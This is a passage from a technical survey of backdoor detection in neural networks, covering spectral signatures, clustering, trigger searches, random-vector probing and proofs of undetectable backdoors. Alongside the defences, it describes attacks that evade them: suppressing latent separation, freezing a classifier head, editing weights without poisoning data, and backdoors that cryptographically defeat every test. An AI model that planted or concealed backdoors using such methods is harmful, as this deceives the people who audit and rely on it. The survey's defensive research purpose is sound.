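Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, score each sample instead of splitting the class. For a class whose samples have the vectors *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, they:

1. compute the mean vector r̄ and subtract it from every sample's vector;
2. stack the results as the rows of a matrix and take its top right singular vector *v*, the direction along which the class varies most;
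3. give each sample the score τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²;
4. remove the samples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number they expect to be poisoned, and retrain the network.

This matrix contains samples, so its singular values have nothing to do with those of the weight matrix in the rank test.

Suppose 19 clean samples lie between −1 and 1 along *v*, with an average of zero, and one poisoned sample lies at 10. The class mean is then 0.5, so no clean sample scores more than 2.25, and the poisoned one scores 90.25.

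Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Adding poisoned cars to the cat class raised its largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, but its second largest only from 892 to 1,031. When they added 250 poisoned images to a class, one round of removal left between 0 and 57 of them. After retraining, the trigger worked about as rarely as on a network trained on clean data. These results also come from an older kind of attack, in which the triggers were small, fixed marks.

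The method removes the highest-scoring samples from every class, including classes with no poisoned samples. With ten classes and up to 250 expected poisoned images, it removes 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are clean. It doesn't determine whether there is a backdoor, so an auditor who wants to know needs a further rule.

### How far apart the groups must be

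Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let ε be the poisoned share of the class, Δ the difference between the clean and poisoned means, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The condition is

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If it holds, there is a distance from the class mean along *v* such that less than a fraction ε of the clean samples lie farther away and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned samples lie closer.

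If 5% of the samples are poisoned, the squared distance between the means must be at least 6σ²/0.05 = 120σ², so the means must be at least about 11σ apart. If 1% are poisoned, the required distance rises to about 24σ, because a smaller group affects the variance less.

The proof starts from the covariance matrix of the mixed class, which describes its variance in every direction:

(1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

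Here Σ_D and Σ_W are the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned groups. The last term adds variance only along the line between the two means. When 5% of the class is poisoned and the means are the minimum distance apart, it adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 120σ² = 5.7σ². Since neither group varies by more than σ² in any direction, the direction of greatest variance must lie close to that line (within 25°, by the proof). The poisoned samples score much higher because the class mean is only 5% of the way from the clean mean to the poisoned mean, which places it 0.55σ from the clean mean and 10.4σ from the poisoned mean.

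The guarantee does not ensure that every poisoned sample is removed. In a class of 1,000 with 50 poisoned samples, it allows up to 47 clean samples beyond the threshold and up to 2 poisoned ones within it. The method removes 75 samples, so in the worst case 47 of those are clean and 22 poisoned ones remain. However, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant, so groups less than 11σ apart may well separate in practice.

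For a finite sample, the constant is 10 instead of 6, which raises the required distance at 5% to about 14σ. The number of samples also has to grow at least in proportion to *d* log *n*/ε, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* is the number of samples in the class. Face collections are poorly suited to this because, if a training set has 30 photos of each person, 5% is only one or two photos.

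### What later versions correct

The top singular vector, *v*, points in the direction of largest variance, whatever the cause. If 1% of a class is poisoned and the poisoned and clean means are 5σ apart, the poison adds only about 0.25σ² to the variance along the line between them. An ordinary difference, such as that between dark and bright photos, could easily add more, and *v* would then point along that difference instead. SPECTRE, a version of the method, uses a robust covariance estimate, which a minority of outliers cannot distort much. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (Tamang, 2026) reports that this amplifies the signature and does better than the original method against several attacks.

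Density-based clustering groups samples that lie close together in crowded regions, so the number of groups depends on the data instead of being fixed at two. In face experiments with the density-based detector mentioned earlier, some clean classes contained several natural clusters. But when Chen and colleagues tried a density-based method on their own data, k-means was faster and more accurate overall.

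### Why a trigger separates the samples

All these methods depend on the assumption that, in the feature space of a backdoored model, the poisoned and clean samples of the target class form separate clusters, while the samples of any other class form a single cluster. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this the latent separability assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*.

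Qi and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, a poisoned picture of a car labelled "cat" still looks like a car, so the network needs a very strong response to the trigger to outweigh everything else in the picture. Only poisoned samples produce that response, and it moves them away from the real cats. Second, the network can fit the poisoned samples with a shortcut, a separate rule that depends only on the trigger. Nothing in training then pushes the vectors of real cats and triggered cars to be similar.

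Natural variation within a class usually causes less separation than poisoning does, because training does not reward the network for distinguishing members of one class. Chen and colleagues tested this by combining the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it with other digits. Their method still separated the poisoned samples almost perfectly.

Both reasons describe what usually happens in training, and neither shows that it has to happen.

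### Spectral signatures on code models

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested the spectral-signature method on language models that summarise Python functions. The attacker's trigger is a harmless change to the code that makes the backdoored model produce a fixed, reassuring summary. The researchers combined three kinds of trigger with three poisoning rates and tried 28 detector settings on each combination, for 252 experiments. Each time, they removed the samples the detector flagged, retrained the model and measured how often the trigger still worked. Without any defence, the trigger worked every time, even at a 1% poisoning rate.

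The usual setting scores samples along the top 10 singular vectors instead of one. Each table cell shows the attack success rate remaining with this setting, followed by the rate with the best setting found.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same change every time | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Change varied at random | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
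| Change adapted to the surrounding code | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

The best setting improved on the usual one in five of the nine cases, though Le and colleagues write that it did so in six. They found the best setting by measuring the attack success rate after retraining, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't do. They suggest choosing the setting by the share of remaining samples that are clean, which a defender doesn't know either. That share predicted the outcome much better than the share of poisoned samples removed.

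The number of singular vectors mattered most at 1% poisoning. Settings with ten or more reduced attack success to 11% on average, while those with one to three left it at 98%. At 5% and 10% poisoning, fewer vectors did slightly better, but the difference was well within the margin of error.

Le and colleagues also tested the standard method on a newer model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, at 1% poisoning. With the usual setting, two of the three triggers still worked every time. Raising the number of singular vectors to 50 halved the success rate of one of them and had no effect on the other.

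### A fused test on medical images

Tamang's single-author preprint combines the two 2018 methods. Each training image's score is the average of its spectral rank within its class and a flag from activation clustering. The flag is 1 if the image is in the smaller cluster and that cluster makes up no more than 35% of the class, and 0 otherwise.

Tamang tested this on 4,708 small chest X-rays, labelled as showing pneumonia or not, and on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The trigger was a white square of 3 by 3 pixels. Tamang used four poisoning rates, including 0% as a control, with five training runs at each rate on each dataset, for a total of 40 runs.

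The table gives the AUROC of the spectral and fused scores, which is the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one (0.5 is guessing). For clustering, it gives recall, the share of poisoned images flagged. The fifth column is the highest spectral AUROC possible with this way of ranking, which was calculated from the class sizes and is not from the study.

| Images | Poisoned share of all images | Poisoned share of target class | Spectral AUROC | Highest possible | Clustering recall | Fused AUROC |
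|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.959 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 | 0% | 0.545 |

The limit is below 1 because even a clean class has a highest-ranked image, and these clean images rank alongside the poisoned ones. On the X-rays, the spectral test came very close to the limit at every rate. Its apparent decline from 0.986 to 0.894 is therefore mostly an effect of ranking within classes, as is much of the fused score's advantage.

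With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, both tests failed even though the trigger worked on 97% of test images. Clustering flagged nothing in any of the five runs, and the spectral score was barely better than guessing. The target class originally had 5,000 images, and the attack added another 5,000, so half of the class was poisoned. Tamang thinks the 35% limit probably kept clustering from flagging anything, but has no explanation for the spectral failure.

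The scoring formula suggests an explanation. If half of a class is poisoned, the clean and poisoned groups lie equally far from the class mean on opposite sides, and squaring the projection removes the sign that would distinguish them. Tran and colleagues' proof accordingly requires ε to be below one half. Nobody has tested this deduction on Tamang's data, but it implies that a defender should look at how the projections are distributed before squaring them.

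In the controls without poison, clustering flagged none of the X-rays in any run. On CIFAR-10 it flagged nothing in three runs, but 1,731 and 1,499 images in the other two, about 3% or more of the training set. The runs differed only in their random seed, so whether a clean dataset passes can depend on chance in training. Auditors should therefore repeat the test with several seeds.

### Attacks that suppress the separation

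Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker can avoid latent separation by keeping poisoned samples close to clean ones in feature space while the trigger still works. The attacker needs to control only a small part of the training data, not the training itself. Other attacks have a similar effect.

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) applied the spectral test to 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and specified which class to examine, which gave the test an advantage. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 images the test selected was poisoned. In the best case, it found almost half of the 100. A random selection of 135 would have included about 17 poisoned images, so most of the poisoned images must have been closer to the class mean along *v* than many clean ones.

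Poisoned and clean samples can be poorly separated even when the attacker makes no special effort to blend them. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10, can have this effect.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence, covering ten attacks, four image collections and three types of network. Tajalli and colleagues looked for traces of the attacks in the images, in feature space and in the weights. In feature space they used the silhouette score, this time grouping the samples by whether they were actually poisoned or clean. They computed it on a compressed map of the space, so the values can't be compared with the thresholds of Chen and colleagues.

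On CIFAR-10 with 0.3% of the images poisoned, a plain patch trigger scored 0.355. Two attacks designed to suppress the separation scored 0.149 and 0.050, and their triggers still worked on 88% and 92% of test images. With 5% poisoned, the second of these attacks scored 0.254 and worked only 30% of the time, so suppressing the separation is not reliable for the attacker either. Tajalli and colleagues warn that a low score can mean that the backdoor failed, so researchers should always report it together with the attack success rate.

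No single attack left the smallest trace in all three places: the image, feature space and the weights. How visible a trigger was in the image did little to predict how visible it was in feature space. A defender whose clustering test finds nothing could still find evidence of a backdoor in the weights.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained normally, with no attacker involved, can also respond to certain patterns as if they were triggers. In its tests, activation clustering could not distinguish sets of clean images from sets that also included images carrying such a pattern. Many clean sets had higher silhouette scores than the mixed ones.

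### No poisoned samples to separate

One of the ten attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured changes the model without poisoning any training samples. They list its silhouette score as undefined because there is no poisoned group to compare with the clean one. Weight Surgery also leaves the training set clean, so it has no poisoned group either.

An auditor who obtained the training set could still run both tests on it with the edited model. If the attacker's target is not in it, the tests show only people whose embeddings barely changed. But they also fail if the target is in it. In the earlier worked example, the embedding of each photo is cos α · *c* + sin α · *r*ᵢ, where *c* is the person's centroid and *r*ᵢ the photo's residual. Subtracting the mean of the class gives

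sin α · (rᵢ − r̄)

where r̄ is now the average residual. Shattering deletes the part along *c*, and subtracting the mean from what is left gives the same expression. The attack removes what centring would have removed anyway. All the distances between photos, the singular values and the spectral scores are the same as before, and k-means has exactly the same data to split.

If the auditor first scales the embeddings to length one, every distance grows by the same factor of 1/sin 35°, or about 1.7. The groups, the silhouette score and the order of the spectral scores stay the same. Real photos differ in α, so the results would change a little, but the person's photos would still not divide into a clean group and a poisoned one.

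Both tests miss a merge for a different reason: they examine one class at a time. The photos of each merged person still form an ordinary group under that person's name, so nothing within either class shows that the two groups now coincide.

### What an auditor can still compute

Parts of the spectral calculation remain useful on clean, labelled photos, which need not come from the training set. For a shattered person, the useful quantity is the total variance instead of the top direction. Scale the embeddings of *n* photos to length one, centre them, and add up the squares of all the singular values. Dividing by *n* gives

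1 − R²

where *R* is the mean resultant length from the check on spread. With ten photos in the worked example, this is 0.30 in the clean model and 0.90 after shattering. The calculation therefore detects the attack, but it contains no more information than the check on spread, which is simpler.

To test for a merge, the auditor can pool the photos of two people as one class. In a clean model, the pooled photos should separate by person. With ten photos of each person and the angles of the worked example, the largest singular value is about 2.65 and all the others are 0.57. After a merge with rescaling, the largest also falls to 0.57, and no direction separates the two people. Unlike in the original test, the absence of two groups is the warning sign.

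These figures come from the idealised geometry, and no published experiment appears to test either calculation on Weight Surgery. The pooled test also has the same practical limits as comparing centroids.

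## Testing a trained model without its training data

An auditor who has only the trained model can't look for poisoned samples in the training data, so detectors for this situation try to activate the backdoor. Some search for an input that acts like a trigger, and others feed random vectors into the last part of the network. Both test the whole model before anyone uses it. An operator can also test each image as it arrives by covering more and more of it and tracking how its embedding changes. Researchers designed these methods for trigger backdoors. None of the studies below tested whether they could also reveal a shattered or merged class, so any answer is an inference.

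### Searching for a trigger

Most searches are designed for classifiers with a fixed list of classes. Neural Cleanse (2019), which many later studies use for comparison, looks for the smallest patch that makes the model classify clean images from the other classes as one chosen class. The auditor repeats this for every class, and a class that needs a much smaller patch than the rest is probably the attacker's target. MM-BD (2024) needs no images. It searches for an input with the largest margin, the gap between one class's score and the highest score of any other class, on the assumption that a backdoored model overfits to its trigger.

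In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) describe two ways such a search can fail. A subtle trigger may raise the target class's score too little to be detected, and a clean class that is very easy to recognise may get an extreme score without any trigger. To prevent both, they suppress each class's ordinary features during the search, so that only a trigger can still produce a high score.

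They explain the idea with a linear classifier, in which the score of class *k* for a feature vector *y* is *w*ₖ · *y*. Some common training methods make *w*ₖ a weighted sum of the class's own training vectors, with no negative weights. For the attacker's target class *t*, the sum also contains a poisoned vector *b*:

w_t = (weighted sum of clean vectors of class t) + αb

We now search for the *y* with the highest score among vectors of length one that are perpendicular to all the clean vectors of the class. The highest score is exactly zero for any clean class, and for the target class it is the length of the part of α*b* perpendicular to the clean vectors.

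In an invented example, class A is clean and class B is the backdoor's target. Class A has weights (5, 0, 0), and its training vectors all lie along the first axis. Class B has weights (0, 3, 2), where the 2 comes from the trigger, and its clean vectors lie along the second axis. Without the restriction, the best scores are 5 for A and 3.6 for B, so the clean class looks more suspicious. With the restriction, the best scores are 0 for A and 2 for B, so the target class correctly looks more suspicious.

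Deep networks are nonlinear, so Yang and colleagues use a penalty instead of a strict ban. They need about ten clean images per class. For each class, they learn a mask that gives every feature a weight between 0 and 1, so the network can recognise the class from the masked features but not from the rest. They compute the average cosine between the candidate input's features and the masked features of the clean images, counting negative cosines as zero. The search maximises the margin minus a multiple of this average.

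The table gives the share of trials in which MM-BD detected the backdoor and identified the right target class, with and without the penalty. The images are from CIFAR-10, and each trigger affects only one source class. In the mixed-label version, the attacker also adds the trigger to images of other classes but leaves their labels correct, which trains the model to ignore the trigger in those images.

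| Trigger | MM-BD | With penalty | MM-BD, mixed labels | With penalty, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 66% | 96% | 40% | 70% |
| Faint chessboard pattern | 32% | 78% | 0% | 66% |
| Single pixel | 68% | 100% | 20% | 94% |
| Blended patch | 52% | 84% | 12% | 78% |
| Noise that varies with the image | 10% | 48% | not tested | not tested |
| Slight warping | 0% | 20% | not tested | not tested |
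| Reduced colour depth | 0% | 36% | not tested | not tested |

The penalty also reduced false alarms on clean models, from 14% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24% to 14% on traffic signs. These rates are imprecise because they come from ten clean models per dataset, each tested five times.

Yang and colleagues made the task hard by using about the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked. When they raised the rate to 10% for triggers that affect every class, detection of the colour-depth trigger rose from 36% to 88%. They also tried to defeat their method by targeting the class "dog" with a trigger cut from a picture of a dog's face, so that the trigger shared the class's ordinary features. The method still found the backdoor in at least 90% of trials. It found fewer of the backdoors planted by two attacks that manipulate the training process to hide the trigger's features, detecting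 60% for one attack and 40% for the other. Without the penalty, MM-BD detected 4% and 0%.

A face recogniser has no class scores, but an auditor could use the centroids of enrolled people as weight vectors. If the auditor applies the restriction to the embeddings themselves, the search can't reveal either class-based backdoor, because each centroid is a sum of that person's own embeddings. The best score is therefore zero for everyone, including people whose classes the attacker shattered or merged.

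Applying the search at an earlier layer, as Yang and colleagues do, might reveal a merge. After a merge, a photo of B scores highly as A even though its earlier features don't resemble A's, so the search could in principle find something like B's face without any photo of B. But a search over pixels may also find artificial patterns that match A in a clean model, in which case A would not stand out. Shattering lowers a person's scores, so a search for unusually high scores would miss it at any layer.

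### Probing the head with random vectors

A classifier consists of a backbone, which computes the feature vector, and a head, which turns it into class scores. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, skip the backbone and feed random vectors straight into the head. If *p*ₙ,ᵢ is the probability that the head gives class *i* for the *n*th of *N* random vectors, the usual statistic is the average

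rᵢ = (p₁,ᵢ + p₂,ᵢ + … + p_N,ᵢ) / N

They flag the model if the largest of these averages exceeds a threshold, and name the class that has it as the target.

The method assumes that planting a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that the head assigns to the target class. Suppose a trigger moves an image's features from *h* to *h* + δ. For the target *t* to win against every other class *j*, the head needs

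(w_t − w_j) · h + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0

where *b* is a constant that the head adds to each class's score. The first term favours the image's true class, so the other two have to outweigh it. Training can achieve this by lengthening *w*_t, turning it towards δ or raising *b*_t. Any of these changes may also draw random vectors towards the target class.

The random vectors need to have a similar range to real features. Many networks end their backbone with a step that sets negative values to zero, and for most of these Yu and colleagues draw the vectors' values from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. For networks whose features can be negative, they use a normal distribution centred on zero. Using the uniform distribution for one of these networks instead lowered detection from 98.1% to 57.1% and raised false alarms from 1.1% to 9.1%.

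The method found 99.03% of the backdoors in 4,850 backdoored image classifiers and wrongly flagged nine of 426 clean ones, or 2.11%. None of these classifiers had been used to set its thresholds. Checking a model takes about 13 milliseconds, whereas Neural Cleanse needed over a day for one large model.

If one model in 1,000 on a model-sharing site has a backdoor, only about one in 22 of the models flagged by a quick test will actually have one. The test is therefore more useful for choosing which models to examine closely than for deciding which to reject.

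*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion method that looks for the same changes directly in the weights and constants of the final layer. The method reportedly finds 97.17% of backdoors, with a false-alarm rate of 0.95%.

An attacker can avoid enlarging the target region by training a clean model first, freezing its head and then training only the backbone on poisoned data. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this reduced head probing's detection rate to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs, while the models lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on clean inputs. Feeding the random vectors into the last block of the backbone restored the detection rate to about 90%. An attacker who expects this could presumably freeze that block too, though the attack might then be harder to train. Inspecting only the final layer's weights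 can't reveal the attack, because the frozen head keeps the clean model's weights.

A finished face recogniser has no classification head to probe. If the developer supplied the layer of identity centres that ArcFace uses during training, an auditor could probe that instead. The signal would probably be weaker than in an ordinary classifier. ArcFace scores depend only on angles, so training can't favour a target identity by lengthening its centre or adding a constant to its score. Weight Surgery doesn't alter this layer.

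An auditor could also build a head from the centroids of enrolled people. Two merged people would have nearly the same centroid and share one region, so neither would receive unusually many random vectors. A shattered person's centroid would be a direction like any other once the auditor scaled it to length one.

Random vectors are more useful if the auditor feeds them into the recogniser's last linear layer. After a plain projection, the output embeddings have no variance along the lost direction, even though the inputs varied in every direction. This test gives the same information as the rank test on the weights and has the same weakness.

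### Covering an image piece by piece

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests single images rather than models. It needs only the image and an encoder, a network that turns images into embeddings for other systems to use. It therefore suits a face recogniser better than methods that need a list of classes do. However, Huang and colleagues tested it on digits, traffic signs and everyday photographs, not on face matching.

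They expect a trigger to dominate the embedding. As long as the trigger is intact, covering other parts of the image should change the embedding very little. Once enough of the trigger is covered to stop it working, the embedding should jump to where it would have been without it. The embedding of a clean image should drift gradually instead. The test has four steps:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and cover them one at a time in random order. Keep the first three quarters of the resulting images, because covering more can make even a clean image's embedding jump.
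2. Compute the embedding of each image, and the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings.
3. Multiply this distance by a factor *s* to get a radius, and group the embeddings with DBSCAN, a density-based clustering method that joins points within that radius.
4. Flag the image if the embeddings form more than one group.

Suppose the first five embeddings of a clean image are 0.002 apart on average. With *s* = 5, the radius is 0.01, so the embeddings form one group if each lies within 0.006 of the next. For an image with a trigger, the first five might be only 0.0002 apart, which gives a radius of 0.001. A jump of 0.3 when the trigger fails then splits the embeddings into two groups. These distances are invented, but Huang and colleagues do use *s* = 5 for small networks. They use *s* = 50 for encoders trained on very large collections, since the embeddings those encoders produce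 for clean images change less at the start.

| Attack | Encoder tested | Triggered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP with a vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision | Image encoder of LLaVA-1.5 | 97.0% | 23.8% |

Some of the misses were harmless. For Drupe, about half of the triggered images that passed as clean no longer activated the backdoor.

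The false alarms are a much bigger problem. In the Drupe test, 5% of the images had a trigger, but only 523 of the 2,661 flagged images did. (The published counts imply that the test flagged 17.8% of clean images, slightly less than the rate in the table.) At the rates in the table, passport gates that check 100,000 honest travellers a day would stop between 17,000 and 28,000 of them. Huang and colleagues accept lower accuracy in exchange for security, and show that a larger *s* lowers the false positive rate but makes the test miss some more triggers. An operator could also respond to a flag by taking a second photo rather than refusing the traveller.

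The test would probably not reveal a shattered or merged person. Neither backdoor depends on one part of the image, so covering a little more never switches it off. In the earlier worked example, shattering roughly triples the small cosine distances between similar photos of the target. This makes the later steps larger, but it also widens the gaps between the first five embeddings and therefore the radius, so the embeddings should still form one group.

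### What the threshold assumes

Each method needs a baseline for what a clean result looks like. Trigger searches usually compare each class with the others in the same model, so an auditor doesn't need a second model. This comparison fails without a large group of clean classes. In an all-to-all attack, for example, the trigger causes inputs from each class to be classified as a different class, so every class is a target and none stands out. A face system's antispoofing network is also difficult to test this way because it has only two classes, live and fake.

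The clean images used in the search can also be unrepresentative. When Yang and colleagues blurred them or changed their colours, detection hardly changed. But the blurred images still showed the same kinds of object, so an auditor can't infer from this how the method would perform with passport photos when the recogniser will be used on street footage. Reducing the number of images from ten per class to one had a larger effect, raising the share of trials in which the method flagged clean models from 4% to 30%.

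Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored classifiers to choose head probing's threshold, statistic and random distribution for each architecture. Because these settings come from other models, an auditor needs no images from the audited model's training set, but does need many models of the same kind or someone else's settings for them.

A threshold can be useless on a model with a different number of classes. For classifiers built on a pretrained encoder, Yu and colleagues used thresholds of 0.179 for ten classes of digits and 0.081 for 43 classes of traffic signs. If a ten-class head responds evenly, each class averages 0.1, which is already above the traffic-sign threshold, so that threshold would flag every ten-class model, whether or not it has a backdoor.

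Even clean models with the same architecture and task can differ enough to cause false alarms. Yu and colleagues also tested BARBIE, an earlier detector that relies on clean reference models, and it flagged 59% of their clean models. They suggest this was because they had trained these models from scratch with different random starts, which made them more varied. Head probing could also wrongly flag a clean fine-tuned model. If a company has ten times as many training images of one class as of the others, the head may favour that class without any backdoor.

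For all-to-all attacks, Yu and colleagues compare a model's whole set of class averages with the average set for clean models. This method detected 693 of 700 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 8 of 210 clean ones. An auditor who doesn't know which reference models are clean can instead rank all the models by their largest class average. In collections with between 10 and 100 backdoored models, the backdoored ones mostly ranked highest.

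BackdoorIDS takes its baseline from the first five embeddings of the image being tested, so it doesn't need other images that resemble it. But the factor *s* comes from experience with particular encoders. For CLIP with a vision transformer, detection failed completely when the JPEG quality setting was below 40 out of 100.

### Triggers in face recognition systems

Most of these tests used ordinary classifiers, but Le Roux and colleagues found that the stricter training of modern face recognisers leaves just as much room for a backdoor. They trained feature extractors of five architectures with large-margin losses, the family that includes ArcFace, and then fine-tuned them on poisoned data. In the most successful version of the attack, 5% of the images had a trigger and the label of one chosen identity. Two people wearing the trigger then matched each other in close to 100% of cases, while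 accuracy on ordinary faces stayed about the same.

An earlier attack on such extractors required control over both the training data and the training loss. Le Roux and colleagues showed that tampering with the data is enough, so an organisation that trains its own recogniser on downloaded photos is also at risk.

A "master face" attack, in which someone wearing the trigger matches many enrolled people and needs no accomplice, was much less successful. It worked at most 15.2% of the time, and did best on models that had trained poorly. This low success rate limits what an attacker can do with a trigger, but not what an attacker can do with Weight Surgery.

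The rest of the system can stop a trigger before it reaches the extractor. In one complete system, the antispoofing network let through only about 20% of faces with a patch trigger. It let through a larger share when the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole face, and the attack on the extractor then succeeded 71.3% of the time from camera to match.

An attacker can also put the backdoor in the face detector instead of the extractor. Le Roux and colleagues modified a detector so that it marked the eyes and mouth in the wrong places whenever a trigger appeared in the image. The alignment step then produced distorted crops, which the extractor often matched with one another, and the attack succeeded up to 93.4% of the time. An auditor who examined only the extractor would find clean weights and normal embeddings of properly aligned faces. To catch this attack, the auditor has to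 test the complete system with original photographs.

The defence that Le Roux and colleagues tried on feature extractors is applied during training, so it may help an organisation that trains its own recogniser, but not an auditor who receives a finished one. The comparison of two recognisers described earlier suits that auditor better.

### How far the published scores can be compared

The three methods report detection rates between 0% and 100%. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons not to simply choose the one with the highest average. It reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that over 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images. About 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Only about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence, and most did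 not discuss what the defence does to a clean model. The newest of the five most commonly tested attacks dates from 2021.

They also ran about 3,000 experiments with 16 defences of various kinds. Several worked well on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but failed on ImageNet-1K, where they either left the backdoor working or ruined the model's accuracy. The one defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K filters the training data, so someone who has only the model can't use it.

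MM-BD shows how much a score can depend on the experiment. For backdoors that affect every class of CIFAR-10, it detected an average of 72% across the eight triggers that Yang and colleagues tested, with 14% false alarms. Yu and colleagues measured 32% on the same dataset, with 26% false alarms. They normally poisoned 10% of the training data, which should have made the backdoors easier to find than the 0.1% to 5% that Yang and colleagues used. But they also tested more architectures and other attacks, and chose their own thresholds. Two of the three researchers in Yang's group had helped to design MM-BD and may have known better how to use it.

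A comparison is more reliable when the same researchers ran both methods on the same models. Yang and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that their penalty improves MM-BD, and Yu and colleagues provide good evidence that head probing beats several older detectors on their collection of models. Neither study shows which of the two new methods is better. BackdoorIDS is even harder to compare with them, because its results are measured in flagged images instead of flagged models. At a 20% false positive rate, an auditor testing models would wrongly reject one clean model in five, whereas an operator using BackdoorIDS would wrongly block one clean image in five for as long as the system runs.

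All three studies are more careful than many in the review because they report false alarms and running times. Yang et al. and Yu et al. also tested attacks aimed at their own methods. The five tests of BackdoorIDS in the table used attacks that predate it, so they don't show how well it would work against an attacker who knew about the masking. Such an attacker might train the model so that the trigger's effect fades gradually as more of the trigger is masked.

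### Language models

These results provide little evidence about language models. Abad and colleagues found that research on text has grown since 2022 but images still dominate. Huang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, which can answer questions about images in words, but the backdoor was in its image encoder and the trigger was in the picture. The 2025 experiments on code models did concern language, but they used spectral signatures to search the training samples. Yang and colleagues mention one detector that examines a trained language model, CLIBE (2024), which uses cosine similarity to encourage clustering among the network's internal vectors.

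Head probing would need substantial changes to work on a language model. The model's final layer scores tens of thousands of possible next words or word fragments, and common ones may well score highest for more random vectors than rare ones do, even in a clean model. An attacker may also want the model to produce a whole false statement instead of one particular word, in which case no single output needs to stand out. Masking is also difficult to apply to language models, because removing one word, such as "not", can reverse the meaning of a clean sentence and might move its embedding abruptly even without a trigger.

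## What mathematical results say about undetectable backdoors

Each failure described so far concerns a particular test, so a better test might still work. Cryptographers have shown that, for some kinds of model, an attacker can defeat every possible test at once, though the implications for shattered and merged classes need careful interpretation.

### What "undetectable" means

Training is partly random, so an honest developer who runs the same procedure twice gets two different models. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines undetectability by comparing the honest training procedure with the attacker's. A test takes a model from one of the two procedures and either flags or passes it. The backdoor is undetectable if every test of a given kind flags the attacker's models hardly more often than the honest ones.

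The definition has two versions, one for an auditor with query access, who can only send inputs to the model and look at the outputs, and one for an auditor with full access, who also has all the weights. Undetectability with full access is the stronger guarantee, because someone who has the weights can also run the model on any input.

A theorem may also rule out only efficient tests, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A slower test might still work, but take too long to be practical. Such theorems assume that some mathematical problem has no fast solution, which is usually unproven but widely believed. Ruling out all tests doesn't require this assumption, but it does require showing that the two procedures produce almost the same distribution of models.

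The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. If *p* and *q* are their densities, it is

d = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

The total variation distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time is ½(0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01. The distance between two groups is also the most that any test's flagging rate can differ between them. If clean and backdoored models are 0.01 apart, a test that flags 5% of clean models flags at most 6% of backdoored ones.

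Such a test is nearly useless. If one model in ten has a backdoor, a flag raises the chance that a model is backdoored from 10% to at most 11.8%, and a pass lowers it to no less than 9.9%.

### The 2022 theorems

Goldwasser and colleagues first proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient test with query access detects it. They assume only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The attacker can use a secret key to change any input slightly so that the classifier's answer changes. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree. But the altered classifier contains extra machinery that checks for the key, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from someone who reads the weights.

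The two results for an auditor with full access cover much simpler models. Both concern networks with one hidden layer of fixed random weights, where training adjusts only the layer above.

- In the first, the hidden layer computes cosines, a method called Random Fourier Features. The theorem assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers depends on similar problems.
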